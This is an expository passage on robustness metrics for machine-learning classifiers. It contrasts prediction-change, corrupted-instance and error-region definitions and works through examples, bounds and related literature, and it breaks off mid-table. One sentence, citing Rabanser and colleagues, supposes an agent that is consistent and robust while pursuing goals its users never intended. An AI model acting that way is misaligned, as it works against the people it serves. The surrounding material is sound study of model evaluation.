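# Relative and absolute robustness: measuring whether a model's predictions survive, or stay correct, when its input changes

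## What does it mean for a model to be robust to a change in its input?

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its input differs from the data on which its developers trained and tested it. The difference may be small, such as noise in a photograph, or large, such as scans from a new hospital with different patients and scanners. Most research on robustness concerns classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed set, such as the name of a disease for an X-ray image. A classifier can do well in its developers' tests and still fail in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) cites a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor lighting.

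Robustness to a changed input can mean two things. Relative robustness is the degree to which a model's prediction on the changed input matches its prediction on the original input, so measuring it requires no true labels. Absolute robustness is the degree to which the prediction on the changed input matches the true label. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input. This classifier has perfect relative robustness because no change to the input can change its prediction, but it is correct only when the input shows a dog. Neither name is standard, and several authors use the same terms for other quantities.

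### Three comparisons

Let h be the classifier and c the true labelling, which gives the correct label of any input. For photographs, c(x) is in practice the label that careful human viewers would give x. A transformation is a rule that changes an input x into x', such as a rotation of an image or a paraphrase of a text. The classifier predicts h(x) before the transformation and h(x') after it, and the true labels are c(x) and c(x').

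To call h(x') a failure, one has to compare it with something. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what that something is. Their subject was adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly in order to make a classifier go wrong, but the definitions apply to any transformation:

- Prediction change: h(x') is a failure if it differs from h(x).
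- Corrupted instance: h(x') is a failure if it differs from c(x).
- Error region: h(x') is a failure if it differs from c(x').

Relative robustness corresponds to the prediction-change definition. Absolute robustness covers the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions, which differ only when the transformation changes the true label. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier that predicts "9" is wrong under the corrupted-instance definition but correct under the error-region one. The name "corrupted instance" fits cases where x' is a damaged copy and the task is to recover the original's label. The error region is the set of inputs on which h and c differ, so an attacker succeeds under that definition by moving an input into this set.

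Diochnos and colleagues turn each comparison into a probability. Under the error-region definition, the risk at distance r is

Pr over x [ some x' within distance r of x has h(x') ≠ c(x') ],

and replacing c(x') with c(x) or h(x) gives the other two. At r = 0 the only allowed x' is x itself. The corrupted-instance and error-region risks then equal the ordinary error rate, while the prediction-change risk is zero. These are worst-case quantities, because one bad x' anywhere within reach counts as a failure. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, instead draw x' at random from a distribution around x and take the probability of failure, which gives average robustness. The choice between worst case and average is separate from the choice of comparison.

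The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if the transformation is label-preserving, so that c(x') = c(x) for every input. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity", and it is reasonable for images altered so little that a person sees no difference. Prediction change agrees with these two definitions only if the classifier was also right on the original input, h(x) = c(x). A classifier with a nonzero error rate fails this second condition on some inputs. On those inputs the model can be stably wrong, giving the same incorrect answer before and after the change, and prediction change counts this as a success. Wang and colleagues reject prediction change as a measure of a whole network for this reason.

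The definitions also differ in what they require. Prediction change requires two runs of the model. The corrupted-instance definition also requires the original input's label, which a test set already supplies. The error-region definition requires a true label for every transformed input. Such labels rarely exist, so Wang and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition instead. Diochnos and colleagues still prefer error region because it is the only definition under which every failure is a misclassification of x'. They treat defining robustness and estimating it as separate matters, and would allow the less demanding comparisons as approximations.

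Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, make the same choice under different names. They call error region "exact in the ball" and corrupted instance "constant in the ball". The ball is the set of inputs within a given distance of x. They object to "constant in the ball" partly because a classifier identical to the true labelling can still have a positive risk under it. Both definitions refer to true labels, so they are two kinds of absolute robustness, and neither covers relative robustness.

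The terms "robust" and "astute" match the relative and absolute pair more closely. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020), a classifier is robust at x if it gives every input in the ball around x the same label as x, and astute at x if that label is also the correct label of x. The share of inputs where a classifier is astute is therefore one minus its corrupted-instance risk. Only a constant classifier is robust around every possible input, which *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives as a reason for wanting astuteness as well.

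### An example with 100 inputs

Suppose a tester runs a classifier on 100 inputs, applies a label-preserving transformation to each, and runs the classifier again. The results fall into five groups.

| Before | After | Inputs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76 | Same |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Changed |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | Changed |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | 9 | Same |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | 5 | Changed |

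Label error is the share of inputs on which the prediction differs from the true label. The classifier is wrong on 6 + 9 + 5 = 20 inputs before the transformation and on 4 + 9 + 5 = 18 afterwards, so label error falls from 20% to 18%. The flip rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes, is 15% (4 + 6 + 5 = 15 inputs). Label error changes by only 2 percentage points because the 4 losses and 6 gains nearly cancel, and the 5 swaps of one wrong answer for another do not affect it. A tester who looked only at label error would conclude that the transformation did no harm and perhaps helped a little.

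Consistency is one minus the flip rate, or 85% here. That includes the 9 stably wrong inputs. Subtracting them leaves the both-correct rate of 76%, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right both before and after the change. This rate corresponds to astuteness when the "ball" contains only x and x'. It is therefore defensible to report label error after the change as either 18%, if only the transformed input counts, or 24%, if an attacker may choose between the original and the transformed version.

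In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions about tissue slides, then reworded the questions without changing their meaning. Three of the models take images and one takes only text. For all four, the change in accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. The researchers consider this instability disqualifying in a clinic, where the same case has to yield the same diagnosis.

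In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on questions that call for free-form answers, with random sampling switched off so that only the wording could cause a change. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy on the original wording as by majority vote across the paraphrases, but the two results disagreed on 23.12% of the questions. This figure is similar to a flip rate, but it compares grades ("correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted") and so misses changes from one wrong answer to another. Counted this way, the 15 changes in the 100-input example would fall to 10. Faghih and colleagues attribute the unchanged accuracy to offsetting errors, with some correct answers lost and others gained. Part of the 23.12% may also come from changes between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which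 don't affect accuracy.

### Matched pairs and unmatched sets

All these figures require pairs, each made up of an input x and its changed version x'. A transformation supplies these pairs because it produces each x' from a known x. A domain shift, which is a difference between the source of a model's training data and the source of its test data, usually does not supply them. For example, if a hospital tests an X-ray model on scans from a second hospital, the two sets of scans come from different patients, so no scan in the second set is a changed version of a scan in the first.

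Without matched pairs, prediction change is undefined, because a given x' has no h(x) to compare with h(x'). Error rates can still be measured, because each needs only one set of inputs and its labels. If the 100 inputs above had come as two unmatched sets, the tester would know only the 20% and 18% error rates, of the figures in the example. The tester could also compare how often the model predicts each label in the two sets, but these proportions can be equal however many individual predictions changed, as long as the changes cancel out.

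Some studies use both kinds of data. In *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022) applied 90 perturbations, such as noise, blur and shuffled frames, to the test videos of UCF101, a collection of clips of human actions. This produced 340,380 altered videos, each with a known original. They also gathered 4,708 new clips showing the same kinds of action in unusual styles, lighting or scenery. These clips have no originals, so a flip rate can be computed only for the altered videos.

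Matched pairs can also arise without artificial changes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift synthetic if someone modified existing images to produce it, and natural if the test set consists of unmodified images. Most of their natural shifts are unmatched, such as ImageNetV2, a new collection made by repeating the procedure behind the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two others pair neighbouring video frames, which look alike to people but can get different predictions from a classifier. A hospital could get pairs in a similar way by scanning the same patients on two machines.

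### Other uses of the same names

Relative robustness often appears under another name. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) uses "perturbation robustness", a term from earlier work by Hendrycks and Dietterich, for the probability that a prediction flips when the input changes. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) defines "semantic stability" for language models as the share of several paraphrases of a prompt that produce the most common answer, averaged over prompts. The paper calls this "self-agreement under paraphrase" and explicitly distinguishes it from agreement with the truth.

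The reverse case, in which a familiar name covers a different quantity, causes more trouble. Schiappa and colleagues report both an "absolute robustness" and a "relative robustness", and each is a drop in accuracy. With A as the percentage accuracy on clean videos and A' as the percentage accuracy on perturbed ones, their formulas are

absolute robustness = 1 − (A − A')/100

relative robustness = 1 − (A − A')/A.

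Their "relative" means relative to the clean accuracy. A model that falls from 80% to 60% and another that falls from 40% to 20% both have an absolute score of 0.80, but their relative scores are 0.75 and 0.50, because the first lost a quarter of its clean accuracy and the second lost half. *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (2022) applies the same two formulas to searching for videos by text. Both scores need true labels, and neither measures whether individual predictions changed. In the 100-input example, the absolute score is 1.02 and the relative score is 1.025, both above 1 because accuracy rose slightly, even though 15 predictions changed.

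Taori and colleagues use "relative robustness" differently. They take a model f and a model f' derived from it with a technique meant to increase robustness, and define the relative robustness of f' as its accuracy on the shifted test set minus that of f. If f scores 60% and f' scores 63%, the relative robustness of f' is 3 percentage points. This compares two models on one test set, whereas Schiappa and colleagues compare one model on two. The measure complements their "effective robustness", which adjusts for accuracy on the standard test set, by identifying techniques that improve effective robustness but lower accuracy on both test sets.

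Writers disagree about what "robustness" means. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* notes that some, including the US standards institute NIST in a 2021 draft, use the word only for how well a model works in other settings and call sensitivity to small input changes "reliability". Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, surveyed definitions for the European Union's AI Act, which requires robustness of high-risk systems without defining it. One group of text classification researchers defines it as predictions surviving word substitutions. The only international robustness standard the EU had adopted by then defines it as a system maintaining its level of performance under any circumstances. The first definition is relative robustness, and the second concerns how well the system does its task.

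### Robust in what respect, and to what

Freiesleben and Grote argue that calling something "robust" is incomplete without specifying four things. The robustness target is what has to stay stable, and the modifier is what changes. The domain is the range of changes considered, and the tolerance is how much the target may move. The target is robust to the modifier if changing the modifier to any setting in the domain moves the target by no more than the tolerance.

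In the example with 100 inputs, let the input be the modifier and the tolerance be 10 percentage points. The classifier is not robust if the target is the set of predictions and the distance is the share that differ, because 15% differ. If the target is accuracy, the classifier is robust, because accuracy moved by 2 points. Opposite conclusions in two reports on this classifier could therefore both be correct.

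Absolute robustness fits the scheme less well. A model whose accuracy is 30% before and after a change has stable accuracy but is wrong most of the time. Freiesleben and Grote accept this. They call robustness "a relative concept", meaning that it refers back to the model's initial state, and they regard decent accuracy under training conditions as something to establish beforehand. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) requires a robust model both to produce correct outputs and to keep them constant under irrelevant changes. Absolute robustness is closer to this second usage, though an error rate on transformed inputs does not by itself show which requirement the model failed.

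Stability is not always desirable either, because a model's accuracy can be robust to the loss of evidence it is supposed to use. When Zhang and colleagues removed the tissue slide, one of their models, SlideChat, still answered 74.41% of the questions correctly, compared with 74.82% with the slide.

In the relative robustness of Taori and colleagues, the modifier is instead the training method, and the researcher hopes that changing it will change the target. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish testing the robustness of a fixed model from improving it. They describe improvement as a choice in training that raises performance over the default choice, for a given deployment setting. Comparing f' with f measures this improvement.

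| Term | What one compares | What changes | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative robustness (prediction change) | h(x') with h(x) | The input | None |
| Absolute robustness (corrupted instance) | h(x') with c(x) | The input | For x |
| Absolute robustness (error region) | h(x') with c(x') | The input | For x' |
| "Absolute" and "relative robustness" in Schiappa and colleagues | One model's accuracy on two test sets | The test set | For both sets |
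| "Relative robustness" in Taori and colleagues | Two models' accuracy on one shifted test set | The training method | For the shifted set |

The domain matters as much as the target. Freiesleben and Grote see little sense in a domain that covers everything, because every model's performance drops in some deployment setting, so no model would count as robust. Tamponi and colleagues, who build on their analysis, want developers to name the perturbations that matter for the intended use and to set a tighter tolerance where errors are more dangerous, as in clinical decisions. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness to every other type. For instance, a low flip rate under paraphrase does not show how the same model would respond to typing errors.

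## How far can the two definitions disagree?

Relative and absolute robustness are guaranteed to agree on an input only if the model classified the original correctly and the transformation leaves its true label unchanged. If the transformation never changes the true label, the two definitions can disagree only on inputs the model originally got wrong, so they disagree no more often than its error rate on the original inputs. If the transformation can change the true label, a nearly useless classifier can score far higher on relative robustness than a perfect one, because the perfect classifier's prediction changes whenever the label does.

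### When the true label stays the same

Under a label-preserving transformation, the definitions disagree on two kinds of input. Stably wrong inputs, which keep the same wrong prediction, pass only the relative test, and inputs whose prediction goes from wrong to right pass only the absolute test. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, 9 were stably wrong and 6 went from wrong to right, so the definitions disagree on 15. Both kinds of input start with a wrong prediction, so the disagreement can never exceed the label error before the transformation, which was 20 inputs in the example. With only two possible labels, the disagreement always equals that error, because a wrong prediction can only stay the same or become right.

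The overall rates obey a similar limit. Let E0 be the label error before the transformation, E1 the label error after it, and F the flip rate. Then

|E1 − E0| ≤ F ≤ E0 + E1.

To derive this, let L be the share of inputs on which the prediction goes from right to wrong (losses), G the share on which it goes from wrong to right (gains), S the stably wrong share, and D the share on which one wrong answer replaces a different one. Counting the groups that belong to each rate gives

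E0 = G + S + D

E1 = L + S + D

F = L + G + D.

Subtracting E0 from E1 leaves L − G. The difference between two shares cannot exceed their sum, so |E1 − E0| ≤ L + G ≤ F. Adding E0 and E1 gives L + G + 2S + 2D, which equals F + 2S + D, so F = E0 + E1 − 2S − D. F is therefore at most E0 + E1. In the 100-input example, F is 20 + 18 − 18 − 5 = 15, which matches the flip rate found earlier.

The result is a form of the triangle inequality. The share of inputs on which two sets of labels differ behaves like a distance. E0, E1 and F are the pairwise distances among the old predictions, the new predictions and the true labels, so none of them can exceed the sum of the other two.

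These limits can be very wide. Suppose that label error is 20% before a transformation and 22% after it. The flip rate can then be anything from 2% to 42%, as two imaginary classifiers tested on 100 inputs show:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 78 | 58 |
| Right, then wrong | 2 | 22 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 20 |
| Stably wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Label error before and after | 20%, 22% | 20%, 22% |
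| Flip rate | 2% | 42% |

Classifier A keeps all its old mistakes and adds two, while classifier B corrects every old mistake and makes 22 new ones. Reporting only the error rates before and after the input changes would not distinguish them. The range of possible flip rates narrows as accuracy rises. With error rates of 1% and 2%, for example, the flip rate must lie between 1% and 3%.

The same arithmetic applies to two models tested on one set of inputs. When developers replace a model with a newer version, "churn" is the share of inputs on which the two versions give different predictions. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of an old model with 90% accuracy and a new one with 91%, whose churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn is at most the sum of the two models' error rates.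 It adds that even inaccurate models can have no churn, because a deterministic training procedure produces the same model every time. The paper concludes that churn has to be studied independently of test accuracy, and the inequality above supports the same conclusion about flip rates.

Any score computed only from accuracies has the same limitation: it doesn't measure how often a model changes its answers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. They scored robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. Classifiers A and B would both score 78/80, or 0.975, although one changed its answer 21 times as often as the other.

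### What a flip rate implies about correctness

The inequality can also be used in the other direction, to bound how far a transformation can lower accuracy. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, prove a version that allows for some changes in the true label. If a classifier has accuracy α, the transformation changes the true label of at most a share ε of inputs, and the flip rate is δ, then accuracy on transformed inputs is at least α − ε − δ. This is the worst case, in which every label change and every flip falls on a different input that the classifier had got right.

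For the 100-input example, the guarantee is 80% − 0% − 15% = 65%. The actual figure was 82%, because only 4 of the 15 flips were losses. Tibo and colleagues call the relationship "trivial but noteworthy". It means a tester can draw conclusions about correctness from a low flip rate only if they know the accuracy on the original inputs.

More stability can even lower accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, treats accuracy, prediction-change robustness and accuracy after a perturbation as separate quantities and derives a formula linking them. The reasoning is simplest with two possible labels. A prediction on the changed input is right if the original prediction was right and stayed, or was wrong and flipped. Let A be the accuracy before the change and A* the consistency, which is one minus the flip rate. If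 right and wrong predictions are equally likely to flip, the accuracy after the change is

A·A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*).

For a classifier with 80% accuracy, raising consistency from 70% to 90% raises the accuracy after the change from 62% to 74%. For a classifier with 40% accuracy, the same gain in consistency lowers it from 46% to 42%, because most of the additional predictions that stay the same are wrong. Liu states the formula for any number of labels, but with three or more labels, a wrong prediction can flip to another wrong one, so the formula's second term can count corrections that never happen. The assumption about flips is also strong, since a model may well flip most often on the inputs that are hard for it.

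The limits are tighter in worst-case tests, where an attacker may pick any x' near x or leave x unchanged. On inputs the classifier got right, h(x) = c(x), so prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. Inputs it got wrong always count as failures under the corrupted-instance definition, but under prediction change they count only if the attacker can alter the prediction. The corrupted-instance risk is therefore at least as large as the prediction-change risk, and exceeds it by at most E0. For a classifier with 1% label error, the two risks can differ by at most 1 percentage point. This holds even if the attacker can change the true label, because neither definition uses c(x'). The error-region definition does use c(x'), and no such limit applies to it.

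### When the true label can change

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a string of n bits, and each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true labelling c is a monotone conjunction, a rule that outputs "true" if certain bits are all 1 and "false" otherwise. The classifier h is also a monotone conjunction, possibly of different bits. |c| and |h| denote the number of bits that c and h depend on.

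Robustness here is the average number of bits an attacker has to flip in an input before the classifier fails, so higher is better. It is a distance, unlike the risks above, which are shares of inputs.

Suppose that |c| = 4 and |h| = 40, and that the classifier's 40 bits include the 4 that matter. The classifier's rule is then the correct rule plus 36 irrelevant requirements.

Under prediction change, the attacker has to alter the classifier's output. That output is almost always "false", and turning it into "true" requires setting all 40 bits to 1. On average half of them are 1 already, which leaves 20 to flip. The one exception is an input on which all 40 bits are 1, where a single flip turns "true" into "false". Such inputs have a probability of 2^(−40), so the exact robustness is

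|h|/2 + 2^(−|h|),

or 20 bits for all practical purposes.

Under the error-region definition, the attacker needs only an input that the classifier mislabels, and can get one by changing the true label. Setting the 4 relevant bits to 1 makes the true label "true", but the classifier still outputs "false" because at least one of its 36 irrelevant bits is almost certainly 0. On average 2 of the 4 relevant bits are already 1, so about 2 flips are enough. Setting the relevant bits takes at most 4 flips, and if all 36 irrelevant bits are 1, the attacker must also flip one of them to 0, so 5 flips are always enough. Diochnos and colleagues prove that error-region robustness is at most 1 + min(|h|, |c|) for any two different conjunctions, which gives the same maximum of 5.

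The classifier's prediction does not change during this attack, so the classifier counts as robust under the prediction-change definition. But the attack changes the correct answer, so the unchanged prediction is wrong.

The corrupted-instance definition gives nearly the same figure as prediction change. The attacker again has to change the classifier's output, except on the 1 in 16 inputs where all 4 relevant bits are 1 and the classifier is almost always wrong already. Those inputs lower the average from 20 bits to about 18.9.

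A classifier with 36 irrelevant requirements looks so robust because it is almost constant. It outputs "true" on about one input in a trillion, and its label error is about 6.25%, as it would be for a classifier that always outputs "false". The following table compares it with that constant classifier and with a perfect one, which uses exactly the 4 relevant bits. The robustness columns give the average number of bits that the attacker must flip.

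| Classifier | Label error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, 4 bits | 0% | 2.06 | 2.06 | Infinite |
| 40 bits | 6.25% | 20 | 18.9 | 2 |
| Always "false" | 6.25% | No attack succeeds | No attack succeeds on inputs it gets right | 2 |

The perfect classifier has infinite error-region robustness because it misclassifies no input. Its prediction-change robustness is finite because an attacker can change the correct answer by flipping about two bits, and the classifier's prediction changes with it. This counts as a failure under the prediction-change definition, even though the new prediction is correct. Diochnos and colleagues cite this case as a reason for using the error-region definition by default, since a perfect classifier can score low under both of the other definitions.

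The constant classifier is the reverse case. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, define prediction-change robustness only for non-constant classifiers, because a constant classifier's prediction does not change at any distance. In this example, prediction change ranks the constant classifier first, the 40-bit one second and the perfect one last. The error-region definition ranks the perfect classifier first and the other two tied.

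Real learning algorithms can produce classifiers like the 40-bit one. Diochnos and colleagues ran FIND-S, a standard algorithm for learning conjunctions, on strings of 100 bits. FIND-S starts with a conjunction of all 100 bits and drops every bit that is 0 in any training example labeled "true". They gave it 7,232 training examples, tried 30 values of |c|, and averaged over 500 runs for each.

If |c| is 20 or more, at most about one input in a million has the label "true". The training examples almost never include one, so FIND-S returns the 100-bit conjunction it started with. Prediction-change robustness was therefore about 50 bits, whatever the value of |c|. Error-region robustness was about |c|/2, or 10 bits for |c| = 20. Average label error was below 0.01% for every value of |c| tested between 14 and 99, so these two measures can differ even when the model is highly accurate. The prediction-change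 and corrupted-instance figures were almost equal, as they should be when label error is so small.

The researchers also tested an algorithm that keeps its conjunctions short, with at most 8 bits in this experiment. For |c| between 20 and 99, all three measures nearly agreed, at roughly 4 bits. When h is short and c is long, the attacker can cause a misclassification with the fewest bit changes by turning the classifier's output from "false" to "true", which counts as a failure under every definition. How far the definitions disagree therefore depends on the classifier as well as the problem.

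The gap between 20 bits and 2 is evidence only about transformations that can change the correct answer, so it does not apply to invisible changes to a photograph, for example.

### Is a consistently wrong model robust?

A constant classifier counts as perfectly robust when robustness is measured by prediction change, even if the transformation preserves every label. Some researchers accept this result, while others take it as proof that the measure is incomplete.

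Tibo and colleagues base their framework on two postulates. The first is that robustness is "orthogonal to accuracy", so a constant classifier is always maximally robust. The second is that robustness depends only on the classifier and the classification problem, not on the tool used to test it. The success rate of a particular attack program is therefore only an estimate of robustness, because a better program could succeed more often against the same classifier.

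Tibo and colleagues begin their argument for the postulates with a confusion in the literature. Some researchers had argued that robustness and accuracy conflict, and others that they conflict only for certain kinds of attack. Tibo and colleagues attribute much of this confusion to different definitions of robustness. If the definition includes correctness, a more accurate model tends to count as more robust for that reason alone, which makes it hard to tell whether training for one property worsens the other. Experiments can answer that question if the two properties are defined separately. The postulate claims only that accuracy and robustness are distinct, not that they conflict.

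The framework formalises this with a random rule that produces x' from x. The basic robustness at x is the probability that the classifier gives x' the same label it gives x. A researcher can average this probability over all inputs, which gives average robustness, or count only the inputs for which it equals 1, which gives a worst-case guarantee. One version of the rule produces only x' with the same true label as x, so true labels can restrict which changes the test considers, but they do not determine whether a prediction passes.

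Tibo and colleagues define robustness independently of accuracy, but in practice they needed both to choose a good model. When they compared three ways of training image classifiers, they chose settings that gave similar accuracy, between 90.4% and 91.2% on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, before comparing robustness. This ruled out a constant classifier. For larger changes, such as blurred or rotated digits, they reported accuracy on the altered images because the goal was to preserve accuracy.

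Some research on language models still uses the label-free definition. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's robustness as the share of inputs for which no change within a given distance can alter the output. A model that gave the same output to every prompt would get the highest possible score.

### Posterior agreement

*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues, 2025) rejects accuracy as a measure of robustness. It requires that a robustness metric not increase as the change in the data gets stronger, and that it distinguish models only by how they respond to that change, regardless of how well they perform the task. Accuracy fails the second requirement. A constant classifier, which the paper calls "robust by definition", and a perfect classifier are equally unaffected by a label-preserving change,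 but their accuracies differ greatly.

Their alternative, posterior agreement, compares probabilities instead of labels. A classifier with K possible labels produces a score for each label, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Let p(1), …, p(K) be these probabilities for the original input and p'(1), …, p'(K) those for the changed input. The overlap for that pair is

p(1)p'(1) + p(2)p'(2) + … + p(K)p'(K).

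The overlap is close to 1 if the model is confident of the same label both times and close to 0 if it is confident of two different labels. The metric multiplies all the scores by a number β, then adds up the logarithms of the overlaps across all pairs, with β chosen to make the total as high as possible. A large β sharpens the probabilities, which raises the overlap for pairs that agree and lowers it for pairs that disagree. A small β flattens the probabilities, which reduces the penalty for disagreement.

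In a simple case, the outcome depends only on the flip rate. Suppose there are two labels and the model is equally confident in every prediction. If a share F of predictions flips and F is below one half, the best β gives an overlap of 1 − F for the unchanged predictions and F for the flipped ones. The average logarithm per pair is then

(1 − F) ln(1 − F) + F ln F.

If all predictions are equally confident, posterior agreement is 0 when nothing flips, about −0.33 at a flip rate of 10%, and about −0.69 at 50%. If confidence varies, a flip between two confident predictions lowers it more than a flip between two less confident ones. Posterior agreement therefore measures relative robustness, taking confidence into account and using no true labels.

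Carvalho and colleagues compared posterior agreement with the attack failure rate, a measure based on accuracy, on one undefended image classifier and five with defences against attack. They attacked growing shares of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The attack failure rate made the undefended classifier look too robust, especially when the attacker had altered only a few images. Posterior agreement showed that the classifier was weak, because it remained highly confident after the attack had changed its predictions. Otherwise the two metrics showed similar trends and rankings.

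This is good evidence for taking confidence into account, but weaker evidence for leaving out true labels, because a score could use both. One of the paper's own results suggests a drawback of leaving them out. In tests on coloured digits, the researchers altered up to five properties of each image, such as hue and position. With all five altered, accuracy fell but posterior agreement stayed about the same or rose slightly. They conclude that robustness depends on which features a model learned in training as well as on how unfamiliar the images are. But someone who needed correct answers would want to know that accuracy fell, and a rise under a stronger change is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the metric should not increase.

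The researchers also used posterior agreement to decide which version of a model to keep during training. The training data contained misleading correlations that a model could use as shortcuts. Choosing by posterior agreement instead of validation accuracy raised accuracy on altered test images in most cases, by up to 16.6 percentage points, and lowered it slightly in a few. Measuring stability without labels therefore helped with choosing a model here, but the researchers still used accuracy to show that it helped.

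### Predictable failures

Rabanser and colleagues give a more practical reason to measure stability separately. In their view, if two agents are equally accurate, one that always fails on the same identifiable set of tasks is better than one that fails on a different set each time it runs. An operator can debug the first agent or keep it away from those tasks, but has no such remedy for the second.

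Their measure of outcome consistency scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over five runs. An agent that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04, while one that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails. The measure covers repeated runs of an unchanged task, but a model can also be consistently wrong when its input changes.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, so a separate measure is unnecessary. They agree that a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Similarly, under the inequality for label-preserving transformations, the flip rate must be zero if E0 and E1 are both zero, but it can be anywhere from 2% to 42% if they are 20% and 22%.

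The argument holds only if the operator knows which tasks the agent fails. Consistency does not reveal this, since an agent that always fails a task gets the same consistency score as one that always succeeds, so someone has to check the answers against the truth at least once. The paper also warns that high reliability scores do not guarantee safe or beneficial behaviour, because an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its users never intended.

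### Guarantees of correctness

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, take the opposite view from Tibo and colleagues of what a robustness guarantee should cover. They criticize certified robustness, a family of methods that prove that no input change within a given distance can alter a prediction. They object that a constant function "is always certified robust" but may be useless. The certificate guarantees that the prediction will stay the same, not that it is correct for the original or the changed input. A user who receives a diagnosis with such a certificate could easily mistake it for a guarantee that the diagnosis is correct.

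One proposed alternative is a "robustly-reliable" learner, which outputs a prediction and a number called the reliability radius for each test input. If the radius is η, the prediction is correct as long as any attacker has moved the input by less than η and the true rule is among those the learner considers. A radius of 0 guarantees only that the prediction is correct for the input as received. A radius of −1 means the learner gives no guarantee.

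A small example shows how such a guarantee is possible. Suppose inputs are numbers, and the true rule gives label 0 to numbers below some threshold and label 1 to all others. In the training data, the largest number with label 0 is 3 and the smallest with label 1 is 5, so the threshold is above 3 and at most 5. Every threshold in that range gives label 1 to 5 and all larger numbers, so predicting label 1 for the number 7 is certainly correct. If an attacker produced the 7 by moving some other number by less than 2, that number also had label 1, so the learner can report a radius of 2. For the number 4, some thresholds in the range give label 0 and others give label 1, so the learner reports −1.

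A classifier that always outputs 1 is wrong at the number 2, but a certificate of stability would cover that prediction at any distance. A robustly-reliable learner cannot guarantee the prediction, because every remaining threshold labels 2 as 0.

The radius of 2 in the example applies if a correct prediction must match the true label of the original number (the corrupted-instance comparison). Balcan and colleagues call this the "stability loss", although it uses true labels and so measures absolute robustness. If the prediction only has to match the true label of the number as received (the error-region comparison), the prediction for 7 is correct however far the attacker moved it.

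The stronger guarantee requires a stronger assumption, that the true rule belongs to a given set. In the example, the guarantee no longer holds if the true rule is not a threshold, and for real photographs or medical scans nobody can be sure that the assumption is true. The definition also has its own trivial solution. Balcan and colleagues note that a learner that never gives a guarantee is technically reliable, because it never gives a false one. They therefore also ask for guarantees on as many inputs as possible, and prove how large the guaranteed region can be.

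Both approaches thus need a second measure to exclude useless models that would otherwise score best. Tibo and colleagues match models on accuracy, which excludes the constant classifier, and Balcan and colleagues measure how many inputs a guarantee covers, which excludes a learner that gives no guarantees. Neither side considers a constant classifier a good model, but they disagree about whether the definition of "robust" should exclude it.

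The choice of definition should depend on what the result is for. Relative robustness suits a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of a transformation, compare training methods at similar accuracy, or find the inputs on which a model is unstable. Absolute robustness suits someone deciding whether to act on a model's output, because they face the consequences of a wrong answer whether or not it is stable. For example, a language model that grades other models' answers could score well on relative robustness by giving the same wrong grade however the question is worded.

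## What if the transformation changes the correct answer?

Most robustness tests assume that the transformation doesn't change the correct answer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls label preservation a "subtle underlying assumption" of the usual formulation. Prediction change compares the new prediction with the old one, and the corrupted-instance definition compares it with the old label. When the correct answer does change, both penalise a model that rightly changes its answer and reward one that wrongly keeps it.

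For example, a classifier may answer "6" for a handwritten 6 and "9" when the digit is turned upside down. Both answers are correct, but the classifier fails under both definitions. A small change can also alter the correct answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. A classifier that still answers "3" is wrong, but it passes under both definitions.

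| True label | Predictions | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
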